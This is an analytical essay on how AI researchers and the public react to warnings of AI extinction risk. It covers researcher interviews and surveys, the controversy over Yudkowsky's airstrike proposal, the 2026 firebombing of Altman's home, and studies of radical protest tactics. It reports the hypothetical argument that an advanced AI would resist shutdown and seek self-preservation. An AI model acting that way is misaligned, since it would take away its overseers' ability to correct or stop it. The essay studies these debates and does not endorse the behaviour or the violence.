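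They also never asked whether a reading had changed anyone's view of the risk. Ratings don't measure this well. The financial forecaster who disliked Yudkowsky's jargon would presumably have given him a low rating, but the forecaster still took the danger seriously.

### What 97 researchers objected to

Gates had interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March of that year. According to *Interviews*, the website that collects the results, 92 were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five were recommended.

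Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people or causing side effects. Those instructions are hard to turn into mathematics. At some point in the conversation, 55 people accepted this argument, while 40 never did and two gave no usable answer. The second argument was that a highly intelligent system would have reason to prevent people from switching it off, since the AI chief executive, for example, can't make a profit if it is off. Again, 55 people accepted the argument, and 36 did not.

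Interviewees who rejected the first argument thought that developers would solve the problem as part of their normal work, that testing would catch failures, or that AI does not need to be perfectly aligned because humans aren't either. The most common replies to the second argument were that nobody would design a system's objective in that way and that people would supervise the system. Seventeen interviewees were more worried about people misusing AI, and 11 thought other large dangers were worse.

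None of these common objections concerned the safety community or its manner. A few interviewees mentioned ideas from the media, and six brought up paperclips, a reference to a well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into them. But Gates did not ask what people thought of the community, and the labelling of answers was inconsistent, so complaints about LessWrong could have gone uncounted. 83 interviewees let Gates publish anonymous transcripts, which someone could still search for such complaints.

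The conversations seem to have gone well. Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Forty-two said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. But Gates didn't ask in which direction their beliefs had changed. A lasting effect was less common among people who had accepted the first argument (45 per cent) than among the rest (about 60 per cent), some of whom may have ended up with firmer objections.

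Interviewees' stated interest in alignment work was also a poor predictor of what they did later. Thirteen said they might work on alignment, usually if they could learn more or find a specific problem that suited them, but none of them reported doing anything new afterwards. The 12 interviewees who did report doing something new had all either said no to alignment work or not answered the question.

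Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), a post about 11 of the conversations, attributes some of their success to manner. Gates thought that the relationship between two people affects how open they are to discussion, regardless of how strong the arguments are, and that being friendly, knowing the subject and having a Stanford position had helped. The interviewees were also paid, and they could interrupt. A researcher who reads the same argument in a long forum post has none of these advantages, but Gates did not test a colder presentation on a comparison group.

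### Alarm in conversation

Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, informally varied how he introduced AI safety to academics. His *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with doctoral students in Europe, at poster sessions, talks and group meetings. He found most people more open to the subject than he had expected. They took him less seriously when he began with existential risk, and found the topic more interesting when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing what goes on inside a neural network.

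He gives a sensible reason for this. When someone tells him that nuclear power plants or fertiliser will drive humanity extinct, he is sceptical too, because he can't think how it would happen. Academics who know of no route from AI to extinction assume that the speaker wants attention or doesn't do serious research. If he is right, part of the problem is missing content, and a frightening claim should do better with a detailed mechanism than without one. He did find that detailed arguments like Cotra's usually worked well. But Gates and Burns's participants liked her essay less than most of the others, so either such arguments work better in conversation than in an essay or the two groups of researchers had different tastes.

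Hobbhahn also stopped trying to convince people and began explaining why some people worry. He compared being the target of persuasion to a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses. Reactance theory predicts that people find such pressure irritating. Doctoral students tended to ignore a blog post but took a paper seriously, even one that had not been peer reviewed. This puts the movement at a disadvantage, because it does much of its writing on a forum.

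Hobbhahn's account is limited as evidence because he chose what to say to whom, recorded no scores and was getting better at explaining the subject as he went. His impression that professors and postdocs were the most dismissive, which rests on a handful of conversations, also conflicts with Gates's figures. The interviewees who accepted both of Gates's arguments had published more widely cited work than those who didn't.

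Some academics do object to the community itself. Transformer, a publication whose main funder also finances much of the safety field, quotes Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. She compared academics' wariness of the community to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". David Krueger, a Montreal professor who works on AI safety himself, recalled that until recently most academics had thought the field "very fringe". He has written on LessWrong that some of the community's old claims, such as that AIs will be rational agents, lead established researchers to conclude that its members are very confident and know very little.

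Saphra and Krueger are describing their colleagues, and neither gives a count. Still, their remarks are a reason not to conclude much from the absence of such opinions in Gates's interviews, since a polite researcher may well keep them private when talking to a friendly interviewer.

Two other reactions don't depend on how a particular essay is written. Some researchers object that many leading safety researchers don't write code and so can't judge the risk. This complaint appears in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of objections compiled by Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks the danger is very great. Yampolskiy also suspects that sensational news coverage has given many AI researchers "Terminator-aversion", so that any mention of the risk reminds them of Hollywood.

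### Unfamiliar terms or real disagreement

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defends roughly the view that researchers reject the arguments because they have never properly heard them. If so, clearer writing should help. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers. Of the 111 who responded, about two thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. Field asked them how well they knew four terms from the safety literature.

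| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Checking and controlling AI that becomes more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as survival | 63% | 21% |
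| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

(In the abstract, Field gives 21 per cent as the share who had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that this is the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

People who knew AI safety terms tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field infers that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the premises.

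The data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing the term instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Squaring that figure shows that the two answers share about 5 per cent of their variation. The strongest correlation between a term and a belief was −0.30, which accounts for 9 per cent. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample could have produced much of these correlations by themselves, because they knew the terms best and worried most. They averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27. Cause could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

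Disagreement explains the view that the risks are overstated at least as well as unfamiliarity does. That view correlated more strongly with thinking that human-level AI is too far off to worry about (0.33) than with ignorance of any of the terms. Those who thought AI too far off were not significantly less familiar with alignment or instrumental convergence than anyone else. In Gates's interviews, too, having heard of the field made only a small difference to whether people accepted the first argument. Thirty of the 55 people who accepted it had never heard of AI alignment. By a rough calculation, about half of those new to the term accepted the argument, compared with a little over 60 per cent of those who knew it.

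Field's figures are more interesting as evidence about jargon. Although 63 per cent of respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is a large part of what the term means. Many researchers seem to accept the idea without knowing the community's name for it, so a writer who uses the term loses readers needlessly.

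Field also describes two worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool think it will have no goals of its own, that people can turn it off and that the risks are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect it to try to preserve itself and want researchers to take catastrophe seriously. The correlations show that these beliefs tend to go together, but not that researchers fall into two camps with few people between them. Average answers to the tool statements were near the middle of the scale. A large majority, 77 per cent, also agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

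The survey also included a small randomised experiment. Each respondent read one of four texts: Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but Field found no significant effect of any text. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, the average ratings of two groups would have to differ by roughly 0.7 points on the five-point scale to be distinguishable from chance.

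So the survey detected no sign that Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario won researchers over or drove them away. Respondents found Russell's piece the most convincing of the four, though it had come somewhere in the middle in Gates and Burns's study. When asked what was wrong with the piece they had read, one respondent complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events" and a lack of evidence, and two others criticized the extrapolation of trends. The first complaint is partly about style, but the other two would apply to the same argument in any style.

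### Does talk of extinction keep researchers out?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) warn that equating AI safety with existential risk may exclude researchers who approach safety from other directions, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt predictions of existential catastrophe to resist safety measures. They connect the focus on existential risk with rationalism and effective altruism, among other movements, and describe the resulting atmosphere as divisive and sometimes unhealthy.

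To show how broad the field is, they searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and ended up with 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, a problem for present systems. Others covered attacks that fool a model with altered inputs, and agents that do damage while they learn. Only a small share of the papers were about extinction.

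Many researchers therefore do safety work without mentioning the end of the world. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed papers and did not ask researchers why they had chosen their subjects, so their review is not evidence that talk of extinction kept anyone away. Their search terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so they were bound to find a lot of ordinary engineering. They left out LessWrong and similar forums, which they acknowledge as a limitation. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) likewise argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other risks, but its argument is about how best to define the field.

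The clearest example of a researcher who was put off is Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich read the questions and declined because many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports 2,778 respondents, about one in seven of those invited. If others refused for the same reason as Dietterich, the survey missed the people this language puts off. AI Impacts has since defended its methods in an *FAQ*, arguing that people underrate them because of misunderstandings.

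AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as bias, reacted angrily to the open letters of 2023. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that one of them, Bryson, called the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction "openly regulatory interference". But nearly all the critics complained that the letters ignored what AI is already doing to people, so they objected to the letters' priorities and would have done so whatever the letters' tone.

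Many other researchers took the possibility of a disaster seriously before those letters came out. In a 2022 survey of 327 language researchers that *Measuring the Machine* cites, 36 per cent thought that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, however, Karanam contrasts the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book with a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, and concludes that existential threat is not what worries researchers most. Both results could be true, because a person can find a catastrophe plausible and still worry more about something else.

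### How old the evidence is

Gates's interviewees in early 2022 were judging systems like GPT-3. Twenty-two per cent thought humanity would never build an AI that could do every human job, and several wanted to see the dangers in existing systems before they would work on preventing them. Hobbhahn noticed at the time that conversations about AI risk were getting easier, partly because AI had improved enough for people to imagine the danger. Field's respondents had seen ChatGPT, but 42 per cent still agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about.

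That objection is probably less common now. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more doubtful than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The interviewers sought out prominent researchers, so the figure can't be generalized to the whole profession.

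The idea that AI might improve itself at a runaway pace was once a speciality of Yudkowsky's. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is about the same idea, and its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Barto, and scientists at Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2022 a researcher would more likely have met the argument on a forum, but can now read it in a paper by some of the most respected people in the field. Several heads of AI companies have also issued their own warnings.

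This change makes the older surveys a poor guide to how many researchers accept the danger today. The surveys may be more reliable on which kinds of argument researchers prefer, since a preference for technical detail over philosophy has little to do with how capable AI is. Researchers who have heard the arguments for years may also be harder to persuade, as the few self-described experts in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* seemed to be.

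## References to violence, and what attacks do to a movement's support

The Americans who read Yudkowsky's *TIME* article in the Existential Risk Observatory's study became more worried about AI, but nobody asked them about its most notorious passage, on airstrikes against data centres. That passage is about how states should enforce an international ban. Some opponents have read it as encouraging private violence, and the accusation became more serious in April 2026, when an attacker threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Researchers have studied how extreme tactics affect support for other movements, and their results depend a good deal on whose support they measured.

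### What the *TIME* article proposes

Yudkowsky wrote his TIME article, also known as *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, in response to a March 2023 open letter. The letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He did not sign it, because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little.

He proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI) and track every GPU sold. They would also limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, and lower the limit as training methods improved. He might have allowed one exception, for systems that work only on biology and never learn from internet text, but he would have dropped it if it complicated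 the ban at all.

Yudkowsky proposed force as a way to enforce the ban. If a country outside the agreement builds a GPU cluster, he wrote, other states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that diplomats should treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange. He did not call for attacks by private citizens or for nuclear strikes on data centres.

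Vice reported in its headline that Yudkowsky preferred nuclear war to advanced AI. It objected that he wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the war his own plan might cause. The headline is harsh, but Yudkowsky did put preventing extinction by AI ahead of preventing nuclear war. However, he asked governments to accept only a risk of war. Futurism quoted his sentence about airstrikes accurately, but the article's web address reduced it to "bomb datacenters".

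Yudkowsky objects strongly to that wording. "Bombing data centres" doesn't specify who does it or under what conditions, so it could describe a lone man with a truck bomb as well as an air force. His original sentence mentions an airstrike, which generally requires a military.

One effective altruist described the proposal as a treaty "with teeth". Another answered that it went considerably further, because Yudkowsky would attack countries whether or not they had signed. Treaties normally bind only the states that join them, so a government that never agreed to the ban could reasonably regard an airstrike on its territory as an act of war, even if the signatories had clearly warned it.

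Readers on LessWrong disagreed about whether Yudkowsky should have mentioned airstrikes. One thought at first that he could have written "make it illegal" without describing the enforcement, but reconsidered because politicians often promise long prison sentences and seem to win support by doing so. Another complained that the article hardly argued for the danger itself, so newcomers were offered an extreme remedy for a problem they had no reason to believe in. A third, who put the risk at about 1 per cent, said Yudkowsky's proposals would look deranged to anyone with a similar estimate and obvious to anyone above 50 per cent.

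If the third reader is right, many outsiders will judge the remedy by how dangerous they already think AI is, and the airstrike passage will mostly confirm their views. A sceptic may also become more hostile, because a claim that seemed odd now comes with a proposal that could start a war. The Observatory's survey cannot separate these reactions, because all 50 of its readers saw the article with the airstrike passage included.

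### How Yudkowsky defends it

After the attack on Altman's home, Yudkowsky set out his position in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He admits that every law, including a ban on superintelligence, rests on force. He distinguishes legal force from an attack because people can predict legal force and avoid it. Someone who pays their taxes knows that the police will not come for them, but nobody can learn what rules an arsonist follows. He wants Altman to live under the same known laws as everyone else, plus one against building superintelligence, and to have no other violence to fear.

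He says he named airstrikes because a treaty that nobody enforces is not a real treaty, and because opponents would have said he had not thought of enforcement if he had left it out. He also believes vague threats cause wars. According to one historical view he cites, Hitler took Britain's polite diplomatic language in 1939 as weakness and invaded Poland, and Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait.

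His own example is North Korea. If it built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, he would have diplomats explain that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the building with conventional weapons. If diplomacy failed, he would carry out the strike despite North Korea's nuclear arsenal, because he doubts it would retaliate.

This is a good argument for clarity between governments, but a weaker one for putting the threat in a magazine, where most readers can neither enforce nor break a treaty and many are new to the subject. Yudkowsky also says *TIME* gave him only one day to write the piece. He had thought the wording careful enough to survive being quoted out of context, and his complaint is about people who changed it.

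He assumes that most people distinguish calling for a law from calling for street violence, and feel less threatened by a call for a law. That is plausible, but he cites no poll, and some readers of his own forum reject the distinction. One wrote in 2023 that someone shot by the police is no less dead because the shooting was legal. That reader sympathised with Yudkowsky for saying openly that a ban might need force, but would not ask any government to bomb data centres, and gave this as a reason for not signing the open letters.

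A commenter on the 2026 post agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that states always punish predictably. He pointed to the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought a king who was breaking the country's established rules. He added that we should neither expect nor hope that sane people will hold back from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. Other commenters disputed his history and his conclusion. An opponent who wanted to show that the forum tolerates violence would quote his comment and leave out the replies and Yudkowsky's post.

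### The threat of 2025 and the firebombing of 2026

OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025. An employee wrote to colleagues that an activist from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", according to a *WIRED* report quoted in Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*. Stop AI campaigns for a permanent ban on AI development, and some of its members were about to stand trial for blocking the company's doors. Callers told the police that the activist had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", according to press coverage cited in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*.

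Later reports identified him as Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the group. Fortune (2026) reports that he disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he had reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in mid-April 2026. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025 and has always kept to nonviolent activism.

The group's first response shows how easily normal protest language can go wrong. It included the lines "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win", which would have passed without comment at an ordinary protest. One reader on the EA Forum called them really inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared that the group's co-founder might hurt them.

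In the second incident, early on 10 April 2026, prosecutors say Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It briefly set a security gate alight, and nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, the authorities say, he went to OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away and threatened to burn the building down. He had a jug of kerosene when the police arrested him there, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026).

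Officials say he carried a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction" and threatened Altman and executives at other AI companies. He allegedly wrote in it that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example" and show that he was sincere. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds an account from PauseAI, which lobbies for an international treaty against building very powerful AI. PauseAI said he had never held a role in the organisation, but had joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier. He posted about 34 messages there, none of which explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

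PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, another group that warns about AI, condemned the attack. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind have no place in the conversation". Stop AI's leaders repeated their commitment to nonviolence in what they do and say.

California charged Moreno-Gama with crimes including the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and federal prosecutors charged him separately over an unregistered firearm and the use of explosives. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that after the plea his lawyer said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI and had suffered a mental health crisis. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb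 Attack* (2026) reports that in June the police were looking for a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

At a hearing on 8 July, a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the defence attributes the accused man's actions to acute psychosis. He has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which means treatment instead of prosecution, but his lawyers were not seeking it at that stage.

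This case is relevant to the argument over rhetoric because of the alleged motive. Warnings of extinction would explain little about an attacker who burned a data centre because of electricity prices, or threatened an AI company because he had lost his job. Counting such attacks together with this one will exaggerate the effect of those warnings. Even if an attacker fears extinction, we can't tell from that where he got the idea, since by 2026 he could have picked it up from a statement signed by hundreds of scientists and executives as easily as from LessWrong.

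### Whether a warning is to blame for a crime

Techdirt's headline called the 2025 threat a wake-up call about "doomer rhetoric". The argument behind that charge is that rhetoric can make violence more likely even if nobody intends it. If a writer tells a very large audience that a few companies are about to kill them and their children, nearly everyone who believes it will sign a petition or do nothing. But if one reader in a million is unstable enough to attack someone, a larger audience makes an attack more likely, and a more certain or desperate tone might too. People who make this argument sometimes use the term "stochastic terrorism" for speech that makes it likely that someone will commit violence, though nobody can predict who.

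Others say that violence follows logically from the belief. In April 2026 a user called thedudeabides5 shared an essay titled *The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence* on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One of the first commenters said that anyone who really believed Yudkowsky would take direct action instead of posting on LessWrong.

This inference assumes that violence would reduce the danger, a premise that its supporters rarely state and Yudkowsky denies. He argues that superintelligence built in any country would kill people in every country, so a ban has to hold everywhere. If one company closed, its rivals would buy its unused chips, and if a researcher died before making a discovery, someone else would make a different one a few months later. In his view, stopping 5 per cent of AI research would only slightly delay everyone's death. He compares an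 attacker to a parent who kills puppies because their child has cancer, which would not cure the child however certain the diagnosis.

He also points to people in 1945 who expected nuclear weapons to destroy the world if every country acquired them. They built an international system against proliferation instead of attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove they meant it. In his view, that system slowed the spread of the bomb far more than the pessimists had predicted.

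One commenter accepted the conclusion but thought the puppy analogy would not reach the people who most needed to hear it. An attacker sees his target as relevant, an executive who is helping to drive a race, and imagines that removing or frightening him will buy time. The commenter suggested comparing him instead to someone who attacks nuclear power plants to end cancer, since the plants are loosely associated with cancer but attacking them still would not end it. Another commenter wanted a version short enough to repeat, saying that only international control of AI chips could be sufficient and that anything else is counterproductive.

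Yudkowsky argues against violence on practical grounds because he expects moral appeals not to move some readers. But a reader who accepts only the practical argument has no reason to refrain if he becomes convinced that his own case is an exception. A plain moral rule against hurting people allows no such exception, and most of the advocates who condemned the attack relied on that rule. Yudkowsky's 2022 post on dying with dignity had told readers not to commit crimes.

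He also accuses his critics of a fallacy, the appeal to consequences. He is right that whether a belief might move someone to violence has no bearing on whether it is true, but this only answers people who conclude that the danger from AI must be imaginary. A critic can think the danger is real and still want those who describe it to choose their words with disturbed listeners in mind.

Yudkowsky replies to that critic that leaders should ask their followers to be peaceful, and do, but that nobody could succeed every time, given how common mental illness is. A society that silenced every warning a madman might react to could not discuss anything important. Altman, for example, suggested that an unflattering profile in *The New Yorker*, published a few days before the attack, might have contributed to it. If so, the same rule that restrains Yudkowsky would restrain reporters who investigate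 powerful people. Altman also wrote that the fear and anxiety about AI is justified, a view many campaigners share.

A narrower rule would hold writers responsible for naming targets, approving of crimes or presenting private violence as useful. The *TIME* article does none of these things, while the document that officials attribute to Moreno-Gama allegedly did all three. Critics could still object to a text's tone under this rule, because a text can follow it and still be more despairing than necessary.

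Nobody has shown whether despair or high stated certainty makes attacks more likely. Two incidents are too few to establish a rate, and researchers cannot observe how many people would have made threats if the same warnings had been calmer. Even if a court accepts the defence's account of a psychotic episode, rhetoric could also have played a part, because people's delusions are often shaped by what they have been reading or hearing.

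Yudkowsky accuses some accelerationists, people who want AI to develop as fast as possible, of goading their opponents towards violence both before and after the attack. He concludes that they expect to gain from it, and tells young readers not to give them what they want. He adds that other accelerationists protested against the taunts, and that the taunters don't represent the group as a whole. He is a party to the dispute, so his account isn't neutral. But both camps seem to agree that violence hurts his cause, since he says so himself and reads the taunts as a sign that his opponents think so too.

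### Extreme tactics in other movements

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff tested how people react to extreme protest, meaning protest that observers see as harmful, highly disruptive or both. Feinberg and Willer had also run the experiments on dire climate messages. The paper's six experiments, three of them preregistered, covered movements that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants read about or watched either moderate protest or tactics such as blocking a highway or vandalising property.

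Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its central cause in five. These effects were largely independent of participants' politics and their prior views on the issue. Participants judged the tactics immoral, felt less connected to the activists and stopped seeing them as people like themselves.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg later found what looks like the opposite effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about the climate. All participants in each experiment read the same description of a moderate group, and they also read about a second group in the same movement. People supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence.

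This is the radical flank effect, the influence of a movement's extreme members on support for its moderate ones, and here it was positive. The researchers' explanation is that a group that organises petitions looks reasonable next to people who destroy property, and observers find it easier to identify with.

The two sets of results are compatible because the researchers asked about different things. In an invented example, an attack cuts support for the violent group from 20 to 10 per cent, raises support for a peaceful group from 40 to 43 per cent, and lowers support for the policy both groups want from 50 to 48 per cent. The peaceful group could then gain members and donors even though the policy would lose votes. The attack can look helpful or harmful depending on which of the three changes someone reports.

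| Study | Tactics | Support measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) | Blocked roads, vandalism and similar | The movement that used them | Lower in six of six experiments |
| The same | The same | The movement's cause | Lower in five of six |
| Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) | Property destruction or violence by another group | A moderate group in the same movement | Higher |
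| Just Stop Oil polling (2022) | Road blockades by another group | Friends of the Earth | Up from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent |

The last row reports a survey about a real protest. In November 2022 activists from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Researchers working with Social Change Lab had YouGov survey about 1,400 people before the protests and again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity that took no part in the protests, rose by 2.6 percentage points. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of the charity.

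That pattern fits the radical flank effect, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment. Everyone in Britain could have seen the protests, so there was no control group, and other climate news in the same weeks could have moved opinion. Someone who starts following environmental news may also become more aware of both groups at once.

### How far these results apply to AI

Blocking a motorway is much less violent than throwing a firebomb at a house where people may be asleep. The evidence on larger-scale political violence is historical. Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by about 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. Wasow estimated the effect of violent protest in 1968 using rainfall, which keeps people off the streets whatever their politics. The violence moved white voters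 towards the Republicans by an estimated 1.5 to 7.9 per cent. But those were riots in many cities, and a single attack that injured nobody should have a much smaller effect.

Yudkowsky tells his readers that movements with nonviolent doctrines succeed more often, especially where the police otherwise function. The best-known figures come from Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. But most of these campaigns were trying to overthrow governments or expel occupiers. Campaigners may also turn to violence when their chances are already poor, which would make violence look less effective than it is.

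Commenters on his post raised other doubts about such statistics. One argued that movements which win by force later hide or excuse what they did, and that few academics would want to publish a paper in favour of violent protest. Another, who had reviewed the literature, gave rough confidence levels of 90 per cent that peaceful protest works, 80 per cent that violent protest does not, and only 40 per cent that violent protest does active harm.

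In laboratory experiments, Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics made other advocates look moderate by comparison, while a radical agenda did not. Yudkowsky has a radical agenda, a worldwide ban that states would enforce, but he pursues it through books, articles and talks. If the finding carries over to AI, his demands alone should not do much to help a group that wants only safety tests look moderate.

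The firebombing was a radical tactic, so it could have made PauseAI or the Center for AI Safety look more reasonable, but only if outsiders saw the attacker and the organisations as separate. The participants in those experiments read clear descriptions of a moderate group and a radical one. News readers in April 2026 learned of a lone suspect who had posted on PauseAI's forum, and many had presumably never heard of PauseAI. If they took him for a member, the experiments on extreme protest are the better guide, and they predict that the organisation would lose support and that its cause probably would too.

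PauseAI therefore had good reason, besides the moral reasons for condemning the attack, to publish the number of his messages and to say that he had never had a role in the group. LessWrong's position is more awkward because it has no membership list comparable to a campaign group's. Outsiders may also treat the forum, MIRI and several protest groups as one movement because all of them warn of extinction. If one of them condemns an attack, outsiders may not take that as a condemnation by the others.

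No published poll or experiment appears to have measured trust in AI safety groups before and after the attack on Altman's home. The closest evidence comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness. Awareness rose between its December 2025 survey and its latest one in 2026. The attack happened between those two surveys, so it did not stop awareness from growing. But a crime can make people more aware of a danger and less trusting of those who warn about it, and the Observatory's question would detect only the change in awareness.

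## What is known about the field's reputation

Very few Americans know that the AI safety movement exists, so few can hold a firebombing or an irritating essay against it. The best figures are for effective altruism, which shares donors and many prominent members with the AI safety field. LessWrong is a single forum in the same circle, so probably even fewer people could say what it is.

### How many people have heard of it

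Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes an April 2022 national survey of 6,130 Americans. The group has repeated the question several times since, with stricter checks because respondents often claim to know things they have never come across.

In early 2025 Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults and estimated that 12 per cent would claim to have heard of effective altruism. But 8 per cent would also claim to have heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers invented to catch people who tick anything plausible. The researchers asked respondents who said they understood effective altruism to explain it. Judging the explanations leniently, they estimated that 1 to 2 per cent of adults know what it is. The estimate fell below 1 per cent when they required a clear reference to its main ideas or leading figures. *Are 1 in 5 Americans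 familiar with EA?*, from October 2023, gave similar estimates, with 16 per cent claiming to know the term, 3 per cent passing the checks and about 1 per cent passing the strictest one.

The movement's thinkers are just as obscure. Only 1 or 2 per cent of respondents recognised the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* spread the argument about AI and extinction far beyond the forums. About as many claimed to recognise an invented decoy. By comparison, 18 per cent recognised Sam Altman and 62 per cent recognised OpenAI.

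Most of the public hasn't heard of LessWrong, so they can't have turned against it, though they may still dislike its message when they first encounter it.

Men were two to three times as likely as women to know of effective altruism, which was also better known among people aged 25 to 45, high earners and graduates of elite universities. Many of the people who report on AI, regulate it or build it fit that description, so effective altruism's reputation could matter a good deal among them even though the public has barely heard of it.

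### What people think once they know

In early 2025, 65 to 70 per cent of the people who could explain effective altruism felt positive about it, and 20 to 28 per cent felt negative. In *Pulse 2024*, a survey of 4,890 adults the previous summer, those who passed the strict test were more divided, with 51 per cent positive and 38 per cent negative. That difference could easily be chance. If fewer than 1 per cent of the 5,600 respondents in 2025 passed the strict test, their figures come from about fifty people, and the margin of error is about 13 points either way. Also, people who can explain a movement often learned about it because they liked it.

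Some of the dislike may come from the scandal at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried ran until it went bankrupt. He had publicly promoted effective altruism and funded a good deal of work on AI risk. Among people who passed the strict test, those who had heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. The scandal may have caused the gap, but people who follow the news closely enough to know about FTX have probably read other criticism too.

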